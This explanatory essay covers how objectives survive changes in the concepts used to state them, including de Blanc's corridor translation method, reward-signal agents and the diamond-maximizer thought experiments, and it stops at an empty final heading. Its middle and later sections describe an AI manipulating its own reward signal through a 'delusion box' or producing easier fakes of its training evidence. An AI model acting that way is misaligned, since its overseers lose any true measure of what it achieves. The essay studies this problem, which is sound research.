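# Carrying an objective across a change in the concepts used to state it

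## What can happen to an objective when its concepts change

An objective is anything that ranks or constrains outcomes, such as a goal, target, payment rule, promise or entitlement. People state every objective in concepts that can change while the objective stays in force. Governments revise the lists of industries, diseases and traded goods that their targets and treaties depend on. Scientists replace one theory with another. An artificial agent may replace the model of the world that its programmers used to define its goal. Somebody then has to work out what the old objective now requires. Writers on artificial agents call this problem an "ontological crisis". *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) used the term for the point at which an agent's original goal may have no clear meaning in its new model.

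People used to buy light bulbs by the watt, a unit of power, and "put a 60-watt bulb on the stairs" was a good way to ask for enough light to see the steps. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, a traditional 60-watt bulb gives about 800 lumens, the unit of brightness, while an LED gives the same 800 lumens on about 9 watts. Anyone who follows the old instruction with such an LED gets roughly 5,300 lumens (60 × 800 / 9), which is far too bright for the stairs. The sensible translation is "put an 800-lumen bulb on the stairs".

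The same phrase also appears inside lamps, as "max 60W", but the sensible translation there is different. That limit is about heat, so watts are still the right unit. BGR's *Here's What Happens If You Put A 100W LED Bulb* explains that an LED labelled "100W equivalent" draws up to about 15 to 19 watts, so it is safe in a 60-watt fixture. A rule of "nothing brighter than 800 lumens" would ban it for no reason. The old category "60-watt bulb" therefore needs two translations, and choosing between them requires knowing what each instruction was for.

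An objective's *intent* is what the people who set it wanted it to achieve, as distinct from its wording and from the cases it happened to cover. A term's *extension* is the set of things it applies to. An *ontology* is the set of concepts in which an agent, a theory or a classification describes the world, and a *utility function* is an objective written as a number for every possible state of that world. Official classifications are unusually tidy ontologies. The UN Statistics Division's *Best Practice Guidelines for Developing International Statistical Classifications* (2022) require every item to belong to exactly one category and successive versions of a classification to be linked. The usual link is a *crosswalk*, a table that matches the categories of the old classification to those of the new one. A crosswalk needs only two columns, but according to *Visualising category recoding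 and numeric redistributions* (2023), it works in only one direction unless every link is one-to-one.

### Five kinds of change

Statistical offices catalogue these changes carefully because they revise their classifications on a schedule. Their shared reference framework, the Generic Statistical Information Model, separates "virtual" changes, which affect only a category's name or code, from "real" ones, which affect what the category covers. Assoumou Ndong (2023), in *Generic Statistical Information Model*, applied the scheme to the fifth revision of ISIC, the UN's list of economic activities. For an objective, the catalogue reduces to five cases.

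A category can be *renamed*. For example, wholesale of fuels moved from code 4661 to 4671 with the same scope, so an objective that mentions it needs only a clerical update. But people sometimes miss such updates, and the revision also reused some old codes for different content, so a rule that cites only the number could apply to the wrong businesses.

In a *split*, one old category becomes several. The class for creative, arts and entertainment activities disappeared, and its content went to seven new classes, including literary creation and visual arts. In a *merge*, several old categories become one, as when web portals and "other information service activities" became a single class.

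The fourth possibility is that the boundaries are *redrawn* so that they cut across the old ones. Guidelines on agricultural statistics distributed by the UN Statistics Division give an example. The old list divides cattle and buffalo meat into fresh and frozen, while the new list divides it into cattle and buffalo. Each new category contains part of both old ones, so the change is both a split and a merge.

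Last, a category can have *no counterpart*. Assoumou Ndong flagged only one such class in the ISIC revision, social network sites, which would have been very hard to link to any specific older class. No old class vanished outright. Both events should be rare in a classification that covers everything, since it nearly always has an "other" category for the leftovers. Other sets of concepts don't necessarily have one. LessWrong's entry on ontological crises gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and whose goals may stop making sense altogether.

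The awkward cases can be common. *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification* (Caskey, Abutahoun and colleagues, 2018) reports that about a third of the diagnosis codes American internists used had an exact equivalent in the new system, while a quarter had links tangled enough to count as "convoluted".

### Translating back, or rewriting

There are two basic directions of repair. *Translating back* means redescribing each new state in the old concepts and applying the old objective unchanged. If U is the old utility function and U' the repaired one, then

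U'(new state) = U(translation of the new state into old terms)

The translation here runs from new to old, the reverse of a crosswalk's usual direction. De Blanc's method for artificial agents allows it to give probabilities over several old states instead of a single state. U' is then the average of those states' old values, weighted by their probabilities.

*Rewriting the objective* means restating it directly in the new concepts, as "800 lumens on the stairs" does.

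Translating back into the old concepts requires factual judgments about which old description fits, but no new judgment about what matters. That is attractive when the people who wrote the objective are dead, or when rival parties bargained over the wording and neither trusts the other to improve it. But a distinction missing from the old concepts can never count, and a state with no old description gets no score. Rewriting the objective can use the new distinctions, but it depends on someone who knows the original intent or can reconstruct it, and it gives anyone who would have preferred a different objective a chance to change it.

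In a 2015 essay on what makes an ontology good, Constantin argued that changing one's ontology generally *is* changing one's values, since nobody can prioritize civil rights without believing that they exist. If this were always true, every rewriting would be partly a new objective. The claim seems too strong for the stairs, where switching to lumens changes nothing that anyone wanted. It is more convincing where new concepts reveal options that nobody could have wanted before, as in Constantin's example of space exploration once people knew of other planets. As a safeguard, Constantin proposes judging any change of concepts by the values held before it. This keeps out some bad rewritings, but anything the old concepts leave out is also left out of the judgment.

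### Why merges are harder than splits

Suppose an old objective values each unit of category A at 10 and each unit of category B at 2. A revision merges them into C. Past records show that what is now C was 80 percent A, so translating back gives

U'(C) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4

This describes the past exactly, since a hundred units of C were worth 840. Problems arise when somebody earns 8.4 for each unit of C and also chooses what goes into it. Suppose A costs 6 to produce and B costs 1.

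| | Cost | Old score | Old net gain | New score | New net gain | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | 4 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8.4 | 7.4 | 2 |

A was the better thing to make under the old objective, but B is better by a wide margin under the new one. A producer who follows the score fills C with B, so the true worth of a unit falls to 2 while the score stays at 8.4. The producer need not be dishonest, and the crosswalk was accurate when it was compiled. But the 80 percent reflected how people behaved while A still scored higher than B. If a share p of C is A, a unit is truly worth 2 + 8p, which matches the score only at p = 0.8.

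Something close to this happened with English school league tables, which counted the share of pupils who reached "level 2", meaning five or more good passes in GCSEs, the exams pupils sit at 16, or in equivalent qualifications. According to Wolf's *Review of Vocational Education* (2011), a government agency set out to include all approved qualifications in these measures and to have all those at a given level treated as equivalent. The Department for Education's *Performance table reform and transparency will raise standards and end perverse incentives* reports that some awards came to count for as much as six GCSEs, and that the number of "equivalents" pupils took by age 16 rose from 15,000 in 2004 to 575,000 in 2010. In comprehensive schools, 54.9 percent of pupils reached level 2 on GCSEs alone, and 76.7 percent did when every accredited qualification counted (Department for Education,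 2011).

These figures show that the contents of the merged category changed, but not how much value was lost. Some pupils may have been better served by the new courses, and the department was announcing a reform, so it had reason to make the old tables look bad. Wolf reported that many level 2 qualifications bring no positive return in the labour market, though that passage is about older students. The reform partly undid the merge by allowing only vetted qualifications to count, and at most two non-GCSEs towards the five.

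Another defence is to re-measure the share of A regularly, which works if the measurements keep up with changes in what producers make. A second is to score C at the value of its worst member, 2. Producers then can't collect 8.4 for B, but they won't spend 6 on making A either. The agricultural guidelines describe a third, which is to avoid merging the categories. The new product list put okra in with other vegetables, so the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization added sub-codes to keep okra separate. This preserves the distinction as long as someone keeps collecting the detailed data.

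For data, the opposite is usually true, and merges are easy while splits are hard. Merging 50,000 tons of chicken with 20,000 tons of guinea fowl takes one addition, but splitting 2,000,000 tons of wheat into durum and other wheat requires information that the old figure does not contain. The standard remedy is *double coding*, or classifying the same records under both the old and the new system. If double coding for one year gives 1,200,000 tons of durum and 800,000 of other wheat, statisticians can apply the 60/40 ratio to other years, assuming it held then too. *Crossmaps* (Huang, 2024) calls the results imputations, meaning estimates of what a survey would have found had it used the new categories. Sometimes there is no ratio to apply. The Food and Agriculture Organization had only a combined figure of 724,894 tons for fresh and dried Algerian dates. It entered all of it as fresh and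 none as dried, so an objective to expand dried-date production would have started from a recorded zero.

The two cases differ because converting data maps old categories to new ones, while translating back maps each new state to an old description. After a split, each new category comes from exactly one old category and inherits its value. A merged category comes from several old ones, so someone has to choose how to weight their values.

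When a concept splits, giving each part the old concept's value is harmless only while the difference between the parts does not matter to anyone. Suppose A, worth 10, turns out to consist of A1 and A2, and the people who set the objective would value A1 at 12 and A2 at 2 once they saw the difference. If A1 makes up 80 percent of the total, the old value of 10 was right on average (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2). Translating A1 and A2 back to A assigns 10 to each. A producer who can now tell them apart, and who finds A2 cheaper, will deliver only A2, which scores 10 but is worth 2. In effect, the old category merged two things of different value, and the split lets producers exploit this. Whether a given split has this problem depends on the objective. The difference between durum and other wheat matters a great deal to a pasta factory but hardly at all for a famine reserve.

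### What a translation might preserve

A translation can be faithful in several ways, and they come apart even for a bulb on the stairs.

A restated objective can preserve *the same cases*, so that the new wording picks out the things the old wording did. Double coding checks this directly by classifying a batch of records both ways and counting the disagreements. On a shelf of old incandescent bulbs, "about 800 lumens" and "60 watts" select mostly the same bulbs. Official statistics tend towards this standard. In the specification of the Generic Statistical Information Model, in a copy published by UNDRR, the UN's disaster-risk office, a category's meaning lies mainly in the set of units that belong to it. Double coding covers only cases that have already turned up, so a check on the old incandescent bulbs would not show whether the two wordings agree on LEDs.

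Preserving *what a term refers to* is a separate requirement. A term can go on naming the same quantity or substance while beliefs about it change. One can check this by going back to the samples or measurements to which people applied the term and asking what the new theory identifies them as. "Watt" passes this test because it named a unit of power before and still does, but keeping that reference also produces the 5,300-lumen staircase.

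A concept also has *a role in reasoning*, the set of inferences that people draw to it and from it. One can list these inferences and check which still hold after the concept changes. A shopper who read "60-watt bulb" could conclude that the bulb was brighter than a 40-watt bulb and that it would run too hot for a lamp marked "max 40W". If the label reads "60W equivalent", only the first conclusion still holds.

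The *numerical difficulty* of a target or limit can change even when the number stays the same. Suppose a household caps its lighting at 300 watts, enough for five old bulbs. Five LEDs of the same brightness use 45 watts, so the old cap no longer constrains anything, and an equally demanding cap would be 45 watts. The difficulty is unchanged if the same performance, computed under both systems, passes or fails by the same margin. Keeping the difficulty constant may still be a mistake. If the cap was meant to protect an old circuit, it should stay at 300 watts.

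Finally, a translation can preserve *the same purpose*. Checking this means asking the people who wrote the objective, reading any record of their reasons, or measuring the outcome they cared about, which here is whether people can see the steps. This check usually takes the most work, and it may not have a single answer. Two people can agree on a 60-watt bulb because one wants to see the stairs and the other wants to limit the electricity bill, and neither has reason to discover the disagreement until the type of bulb changes.

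## A robot that finds its corridor is longer than it thought

In a 2011 paper, de Blanc tries to automate translating back. The agent's utility function covers only its old model of the world, and the agent has nobody to ask what the goal was for. De Blanc imagines that, before the agent was switched on, programmers would write the utility function for a model they understand and a procedure would extend it to every other model the agent might adopt.

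### Two models of a corridor

The procedure works on *finite state models*. In such a model, the world is always in one of a finite number of hidden states, which the agent does not observe directly. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. The new state depends on the action and the previous state, and the reading depends only on the new state. Both can be partly random.

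Two kinds of table describe the model completely. Each action x has a *transition matrix* Tˣ, whose columns list the probability of each next state, given the current one. The *output matrix* A lists the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models' tables, respectively.

De Blanc's agent believes that it is standing in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and if it walks into an end wall it stays where it is. Its sensor distinguishes the left end, the right end and "neither", so squares 2 and 3 look identical. This is the old matrix for stepping right:

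| | from 1 | from 2 | from 3 | from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| to 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent's goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares.

### Finding the translation

De Blanc writes the translation, with its probabilities over old states, as a table φ.

De Blanc sets three requirements for φ. The structure of the two models alone should determine it, so the labels on the states make no difference. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from their labels, φ should be the relabelling that matches them up. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be close to such a relabelling. De Blanc argues that the last requirement matters in practice because both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble it and therefore resemble the other. This argument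 seems reasonable for a corridor with an extra square, but much less convincing for his motivating case, an agent that moves from classical to quantum physics, where the new model may contain nothing that looks like an atom.

To turn the requirements into something a computer can minimize, he adds a second table, φ⁻¹, which maps old states to new ones and need not be a true inverse. He then asks that each model be able to simulate the other, which computer scientists call *bisimulation*. To predict what stepping right does in the five-square corridor, the agent could translate its current square into old squares, look up the step in the old model, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to the new model's prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree on sensor readings.

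De Blanc measures "close" by *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. If p is the true distribution over outcomes and q is the predicted one, then

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This is zero when the prediction is perfect. If an outcome is certain and the prediction gave it a probability of 0.36, the divergence is −ln 0.36, about 1.02. If the prediction gave it no chance at all, the divergence is infinite. For a pair of matrices, one adds up the divergences of their columns. The quantity to minimize is

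Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The printed formula mistakenly has φ⁻¹A₀φ instead of A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ instead of A₁φ⁻¹ in its two sensor terms. Those products are undefined, because A₀ produces three sensor readings and φ⁻¹ takes four old squares as input. De Blanc's surrounding text has the correct version.

Researchers who study causal models use a similar test. In *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (2023), a translation from a detailed model to a coarse one is exact if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. The translation's error is the difference between the two results.

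### Four squares become five

De Blanc searched by hill climbing, which means starting from random tables and keeping small changes that improve the total. The best φ from ten runs was:

| | new 1 | new 2 | new 3 | new 4 | new 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal assigns 1 to old square 4 and 0 to the rest. Its translation through φ assigns 1 to new square 5 and 0 to the rest, so the agent walks to the right end, which is the desired result.

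This is an easy goal, though, because no other old square produces the same sensor reading as the right end. If φ sent new square 5 entirely to any other old square, the penalty would be infinite.

Suppose φ sent the new middle square entirely to old square 2. A step left would then lead to old square 1, which φ⁻¹ translates as new square 1. The agent would actually be in new square 2, which had been predicted with probability zero, so the penalty would again be infinite. Sending the middle square entirely to old square 3 causes the same problem for a step right. Splitting it evenly between the two gives the true outcome a probability of about 0.36 in each direction, so the prediction is poor but the penalty is finite.

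De Blanc's observation that translating there and back nearly recovers the original information holds for the ends of the corridor but not for the new middle square. That square returns as itself with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to return as either of its neighbours (0.360 and 0.355). In the matrix for the opposite round trip, he also prints 0.137 where multiplying the two tables gives about 0.001.

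### Which square was the third?

Now give the agent a goal that de Blanc does not try: "stand in the third of the four squares". The same φ gives the five new squares the values

0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0

so the agent goes to the fourth square.

The old utility function has a 1 in the third position but doesn't record why, so it doesn't determine where the robot should stand in the new corridor. In the old corridor, the third square from the left was also the second from the right. In the new one, these are different squares. If the robot was supposed to stand by a socket two steps from the left-hand door, it should now stand in square 3. If it was supposed to leave one free square in front of the right-hand door, it should stand in square 4.

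The criterion also fails to single out one pair of tables, because a different pair scores equally well. In this alternative, new squares 1, 2 and 3 map to old squares 1, 2 and 3, new square 5 maps to old square 4, and new square 4 is split evenly between old squares 3 and 4. In the other direction, old squares 1 and 2 map to new squares 1 and 2, old square 3 maps to new square 3 with probability 0.71 and to new square 4 otherwise, and old square 4 maps to new square 5 with probability 0.71 and to new square 4 otherwise. The corrected formula gives this pair a total of 6.79. De Blanc's published tables total 6.88, but smoothing out the small irregularities left by hill climbing brings them to 6.79 too. The alternative predicts sensor readings worse, since it gives about a one-half probability of seeing the right end from new square 4, but it predicts movements better by exactly the same amount.

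| Old goal | Values under de Blanc's φ | Values under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Right end | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Third square | 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0.5, 0 |

Both translations send the first agent to the right end, but they send the second agent to different squares. De Blanc reports that his program found several local optima, meaning solutions that no small change improves, and the alternative translation is one too. The second agent's final square could therefore depend on the random numbers that the search started from.

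How the robot found out that the corridor was longer might break the tie. If it had walked from the left and met an unexpected square just before the right-hand wall, the old third square would still be the third. A critic on the forum LessWrong argued that whatever leads an agent to adopt a new model usually suggests a translation as well. Special relativity, for example, came with a rule for combining velocities. De Blanc's method can't take this evidence into account because it uses only the structure of the finished models.

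### Two states that look alike

A more serious difficulty arises when two states in the old model differ only in worth. Suppose a supplier fills a tank with either medicine or water before a robot arrives. The robot can chill the tank, leave it alone or empty it. Its utility function assigns 10 to a tank of medicine, 4 to an empty tank and 0 to a tank of water. In its old model, the two liquids look the same and respond identically to every action. The robot thinks they are equally likely, so it values a full tank at 5 on average and leaves it full.

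Then the robot adopts a better model, in which one of the two liquids turns cloudy when chilled. Should it empty the cloudy tanks or the clear ones?

De Blanc's criterion doesn't determine whether the clear liquid is the medicine or the water. Let P be the table that swaps the two old states. Since they behave and look alike, PT₀ˣP⁻¹ = T₀ˣ for every action, and A₀P = A₀. Replacing φ with Pφ and φ⁻¹ with φ⁻¹P⁻¹ therefore leaves every term in the total unchanged. So for any translation that makes the clear liquid the medicine, there is an equally good one that makes it the water, and a robot using the wrong one would pour the medicine away. A translation that blends the two evenly gives both liquids a value of 5, and the robot then never empties anything, even though it can now tell the liquids apart.

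A person would ask which liquid is the medicine, and might look it up. But "medicine" is a label, and the first requirement makes labels irrelevant. That requirement lets the method work on any pair of models, and it also removes the only thing that connected the state to what the programmers cared about. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a similar gap in causal modelling. A coarse model can pass the formal test for an exact match with a detailed one even after someone rearranges equally probable values in a way that makes no causal sense.

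### Other objections

Another complaint on LessWrong was that the translated utility function can have jumps. Suppose an agent wants to be as far as possible along a ruler marked in centimetres, and then learns to see millimetres. If φ rounds each millimetre mark down to a centimetre, the new utility function is a staircase, and the agent sees no benefit in moving nine millimetres forward from a centimetre mark. The proposed repair was to choose the smoothest or simplest new utility function whose average over each centimetre equals the old value. This requires deciding what counts as smooth or simple, which the old objective does not specify.

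The corridor example suggests that the problem is smaller than the critic feared, because φ can blend old states. If the old squares are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, de Blanc's φ gives the new squares values of 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3, with no jump in the middle. It is unclear whether φ would also avoid a jump in a tenfold refinement.

Readers also asked why de Blanc chose Kullback-Leibler divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions. He does fix the order, treating each model's own matrices as true and the translated ones as approximations, but he does not argue for this measure over others. The choice affects the result because the measure's infinite penalties force the blend in the middle square.

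Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, doubted that a good general procedure has to exist. In his example, a robot collects spare change until a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with particle physics, and its utility function crashes because the new model has no coins. He suggests that humans mostly avoid this by keeping their everyday concepts and values and using physics only for particular predictions. One commenter replied that the problem is that there are too many solutions, since a great many translations would keep the robot collecting change in familiar surroundings. The tie in the corridor is a small example of this.

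Another commenter on Wei Dai's essay proposed chaining two processes the agent already has, one that forms its old picture from the world and one that assigns that picture a value. This uses the actual connection between the old concepts and the world, which de Blanc's method ignores. But it fails when the old model can't account for what the agent observes. A robot that takes three steps right from the left end of the five-square corridor expects to see the right-hand wall. Instead it sees "neither", a reading to which its old model gave zero probability, so it has no old picture to evaluate.

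De Blanc tests the method only on the corridor. He calls it "ad-hoc" and says it is computationally intractable for large models. Both models must have the same actions and sensor readings, so the method does not apply to a robot that gets a new camera. He leaves open how to handle time steps of different lengths, continuous models and larger models with internal structure.

### Later work on matching models

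Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, still listed ontological crises among the major open problems for agents that are part of the world they model. The mathematics of comparing models has advanced since then. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define a distance between a state s in one model and a state s′ in another:

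d(s, s′) = maxₐ { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γW }

R₁ and R₂ are the rewards for taking action a in each model, and γ is the discount on future rewards. To compute W, multiply each amount of probability moved by the distance d it moves, add these products, and take the smallest total over all ways of rearranging one model's next-state probabilities into the other's. Tao and colleagues prove that the best achievable values of the two states differ by at most d. They also bound the loss when an agent applies its old policy in a new model by mapping new states to old ones, the same direction as de Blanc's φ.

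This gives stronger guarantees than hill climbing on a corridor. But the formula requires the rewards in both models, and a translation of the goal has to supply the reward in the new one. We can use the metric to check a proposed translation, or to carry over a learned skill once somebody has restated the goal.

It also assumes direct access to the underlying states. *BIFROST* (2026), which is about moving robots from simulation to reality, relaxes that assumption by using paired data from both settings to compare states in a learned internal representation. Paired data link two models roughly as double coding links two classifications. They would also help with the tank if some pairs came from tanks with known contents.

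### Goals stated in sensor readings

An agent could avoid ontological crises if its goal referred only to its own sensor readings, since these stay the same whatever model it adopts. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which maximizes a reward signal, works this way. In the corridor, a robot whose goal was to get the right-end reading would not need φ.

De Blanc rejects this approach because people who build agents care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. An agent that cares about the signal may try to manipulate it.

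*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) sets out an argument by Ring and Orseau that makes the worry more exact. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it likes. Suppose P is the agent's probability that the box exists, and r is the average reward it expects without using the box if the box does exist, where the maximum reward is 1. Using the box is then worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P), so the agent expects more reward from using the box whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.8, the threshold is about 0.83, and exploration can raise P above that.

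Hibbard's remedy is to have the agent learn a model of its environment and compute utility from the model's state. Faking the observations no longer helps, because the agent's model includes the fakery. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likewise finds that an agent whose utility depends only on the inner state of the world has no incentive to delude itself, while an agent that maximizes a reward signal has a strong incentive to do so.

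But the original problem returns with a utility function over a learned model, because the designer has to write the function before the model exists. Hibbard proposes that the designer supply specifications, such as descriptions, images or sounds, which the agent matches to structures in whatever model it learns. This uses information that de Blanc's method discards, and a good description of the medicine would settle which tank to empty. Hibbard accepts that a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching.

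*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* takes a middle course between goals about readings and goals about states by attaching rewards to what the agent *would* observe if it acted in various ways. An "instrumental state" is a complete set of such predictions, giving the probability of every observation after every possible course of action. Any model with the same actions and sensors implies an instrumental state for each of its own states, so a reward on instrumental states applies in every such model without translation. The essay proves that for each such reward, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of it. For example, a robot that has to sort balls by weight may not know whether gold or silver is heavier, but it can weigh one of each.

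This approach requires two states that no experiment can tell apart to have the same reward. It removes the symmetry objection by forbidding the goals that give rise to it. The essay compares such a goal to caring about an invisible being whose existence makes no difference to anything. The comparison is a little unfair to the tank example, because the old model lacked a test that the new one has. In that example, the programmers would have had to say in advance what observation would reveal medicine.

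The approach also has trouble with outcomes the agent will not be around to observe. A bodyguard robot that blocks a bullet with its body can't run an experiment afterwards to see whether its client survived, and the essay's basic framework does not allow for a sacrifice that depends on the answer.

It also doesn't remove the need to interpret goals that already exist in a single model. The essay expresses doubt that de Blanc's map would produce a valid reward on instrumental states, and suggests looking for the simplest valid reward that agrees with the old goal. "The third of four squares" has two simple candidates. One is defined by walking left and counting two steps to the wall, the other by walking right and counting one. Both pick out the same square in the old corridor, but in the new one the first picks out square 3 and the second square 4.

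## A machine told to make diamond that then learns nuclear physics

"The third of four squares" was ambiguous because nobody had said which wall to count from. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) chose a goal that seems to avoid this kind of ambiguity, turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. A carbon atom counts as diamond if it forms covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, with exactly four other carbon atoms. An early version of the definition said three, which describes graphite, until a reader pointed out the mistake. The score for a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way.

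Yudkowsky, who works on AI safety, chose the goal of filling the universe with diamond because it is simple, not because anyone wants it. If nobody can specify even a simple goal for a machine with unlimited computing power, then the complexity of human values is not the whole reason they are hard to give to a machine. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, commented that he doubted diamond would be much easier than the things people care about.

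*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky started, distinguishes two ways programmers could get stuck. They may not know what diamond ultimately consists of, since carbon nuclei contain protons, protons contain quarks, and quarks might contain something else. Or they may know exactly what diamond is but be unable to find it in the machine's model of the world.

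### Nowhere to look

AIXI, a theoretical reward maximizer, shows how hard it can be to find diamond in a model. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that take the agent's actions as input and predict the sensor readings and rewards that will follow. Programs that predict well gain weight, and AIXI takes the actions with the highest expected reward under the weighted programs. A finite version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs that are shorter than *l* bits and run in less than time *t*.

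Suppose AIXI sees the world through a webcam. Each of its hypotheses is a program that predicts the webcam's bits, so AIXI's programmers know what the program's output means. They don't know what anything inside the program means. It might contain an atom-by-atom model of the room in some unknown format. Arbital's extreme example is a program that simulates a whole universe, finds an advanced civilization in it, and gives that civilization a reason to predict AIXI's next bit. To count diamonds with this program, someone would have to find the civilization, decode its thoughts, and hope that it had already worked out how much diamond there was in AIXI's world.

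The programmers can only make AIXI maximize something about its inputs, such as how many pictures of diamonds it receives. A hijacked webcam that fed it those pictures would then serve as its delusion box.

### An agent that believes only in atoms

Arbital then describes hypothetical programmers who know about atoms but not what is inside them. They build "AIXI-atomic", an agent whose hypotheses are all simulated universes of classical atoms. Each atom is a token with a type number for its element (6 for carbon), followed by a list of the atoms it bonds with. The utility function counts the type-6 tokens whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 tokens, and this rule works in every universe the agent can consider.

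Classical physics gets some ordinary phenomena wrong (it predicts that hot objects give off unlimited ultraviolet light), so the programmers in the thought experiment add ad hoc rules that reproduce everything they have observed. They also give the agent a fixed way to predict its webcam's readings by tracing simulated light into a simulated camera.

The agent weights each atomic universe by how well that universe has predicted the readings so far. For each available action, it calculates how much diamond would result in each universe, takes the weighted average, and picks the action with the highest average. If the world consisted of classical atoms, this agent would be a diamond maximizer.

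Then the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. A physicist would conclude that atoms have parts, but none of the agent's hypotheses allows this. The hypotheses that describe straightforward atomic universes predict the wrong readings and lose nearly all their weight. The simplest hypothesis that still fits describes a universe containing an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam.

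The agent now believes that the laboratory it sees is a simulation, and that the diamonds there contain no carbon of the kind it counts. In its view, that carbon is in the outer universe, where the computer running the simulation is. The agent therefore chooses its actions for their effects on a universe that doesn't exist, and would make diamond in our world only by accident. Arbital says it isn't obvious how the agent would behave.

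### Disbelief and indifference

AIXI-atomic gives zero probability to worlds made of quarks. Compare it with an open-minded agent that believes in quarks but still counts only indivisible carbon atoms. Every outcome in a quark world then gets the same value, c. For an action *a*, the open-minded agent's expected utility is

EU(a) = Σ P(w) U(w, a) + P(quark worlds) × c

where the sum covers the atomic worlds *w*. The last term is the same for every action, so it can't affect which action comes out best. If the two agents started with the same relative weights on the atomic worlds, the sum is just AIXI-atomic's expected utility multiplied by a constant. They therefore make the same choices. New evidence doesn't separate them, because it changes the relative weights of the atomic worlds in the same way for both.

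For example, suppose the open-minded agent is 99.9999 percent sure that it lives in a quark world. Plan A would turn a mountain into diamond but works only in a quark world, while plan B would make five atoms' worth of diamond and works only in an atomic world. With c = 0, plan A is worth 0 and plan B is worth 0.000005, so the agent chooses B. AIXI-atomic, which is certain that the world is atomic, values the plans at 0 and 5 and also chooses B.

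Adding quark worlds to AIXI-atomic's hypotheses is therefore not enough. If the programmers leave the counting rule unchanged, they get the open-minded agent, which has accurate beliefs but still ignores the mountain.

### Finding diamond again

The common-sense reaction to learning nuclear physics is that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along. Arbital uses the term *utility rebinding* for rewriting the goal to match, so that "type-6 token" becomes "nucleus with six protons". According to Arbital, nobody had even a candidate formula for doing this automatically. That seems too strong, since de Blanc's map between models is a candidate, although it is impractical for models of this size.

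Programmers today could write "six protons" from the start, but they would then be relying on current physics just as the imaginary programmers relied on atoms. People have known about quantum fields for only about a century.

The machine may run into trouble before it discovers new physics. A realistic machine would model the world at several levels, thinking about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. According to Arbital, such a machine would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it discovered what lies beneath quarks, and this could break the counting rule just as thoroughly. Its utility function would have to work at several levels at once. That is awkward under the common assumption that a rational agent's preferences assign a number to each complete physical configuration of the universe. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility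 Functions* argues against this assumption.

Another repair is to limit the hypotheses to a language that programmers can read. Arbital's example is dynamic Bayesian networks, which represent the world as variables that influence one another over time. They are very general, but unlike an arbitrary program, they show what causes what. In a rich enough language of this kind, the best hypothesis might already contain diamond as, say, category 803,844, and the programmers would only have to find it in a list. But the most natural network might simulate some other program, and then diamond would be hidden inside that program.

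The programmers also need a way to recognize the right category. They could search by structure, but "a thing bonded to four similar things" also describes silicon crystals. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on getting trained models to reveal what they know, sketches a looser way to search when the model reasons in quarks. People would tell the model that diamond is some configuration of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the Earth's mantle. A few such facts might single out diamond, and people could check the result against everything else they know about it. The main difficulty is that the same facts may also fit "whatever a person would take to be diamond".

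Programmers could instead show the agent labelled pictures and tell it that diamond is what caused them. As with Hibbard's agent, faking the pictures would achieve nothing. But the photographer and the lamp also helped cause the pictures, so someone has to specify which cause matters. The agent also has to treat the cause as a historical fact, or it might arrange for something easier to produce than diamond to cause such pictures in future. Arbital describes a stranger problem, credited to Christiano. A distant superintelligence could commit itself to simulating many agents that can't tell themselves apart from this one. The most probable cause of the agent's pictures would then be whatever the superintelligence wanted.

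When several candidates remain, Arbital recommends asking the programmers, but the agent has to find them first. If its goal describes programmers as things made of indivisible carbon atoms, it will find none once it models the universe as quantum fields. Defining them as the people who appear on a particular webcam makes the agent depend on that webcam, and any more general definition could fail when the model changes.

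Arbital concedes that programmers might avoid this problem if they can read changes to the machine's model as fast as they happen. Pärnpuu (2016) similarly observed in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* that the problem had not yet come up in practice, because programmers of the systems of the time either fixed the concepts or supervised the changes.

### Is carbon-14 carbon?

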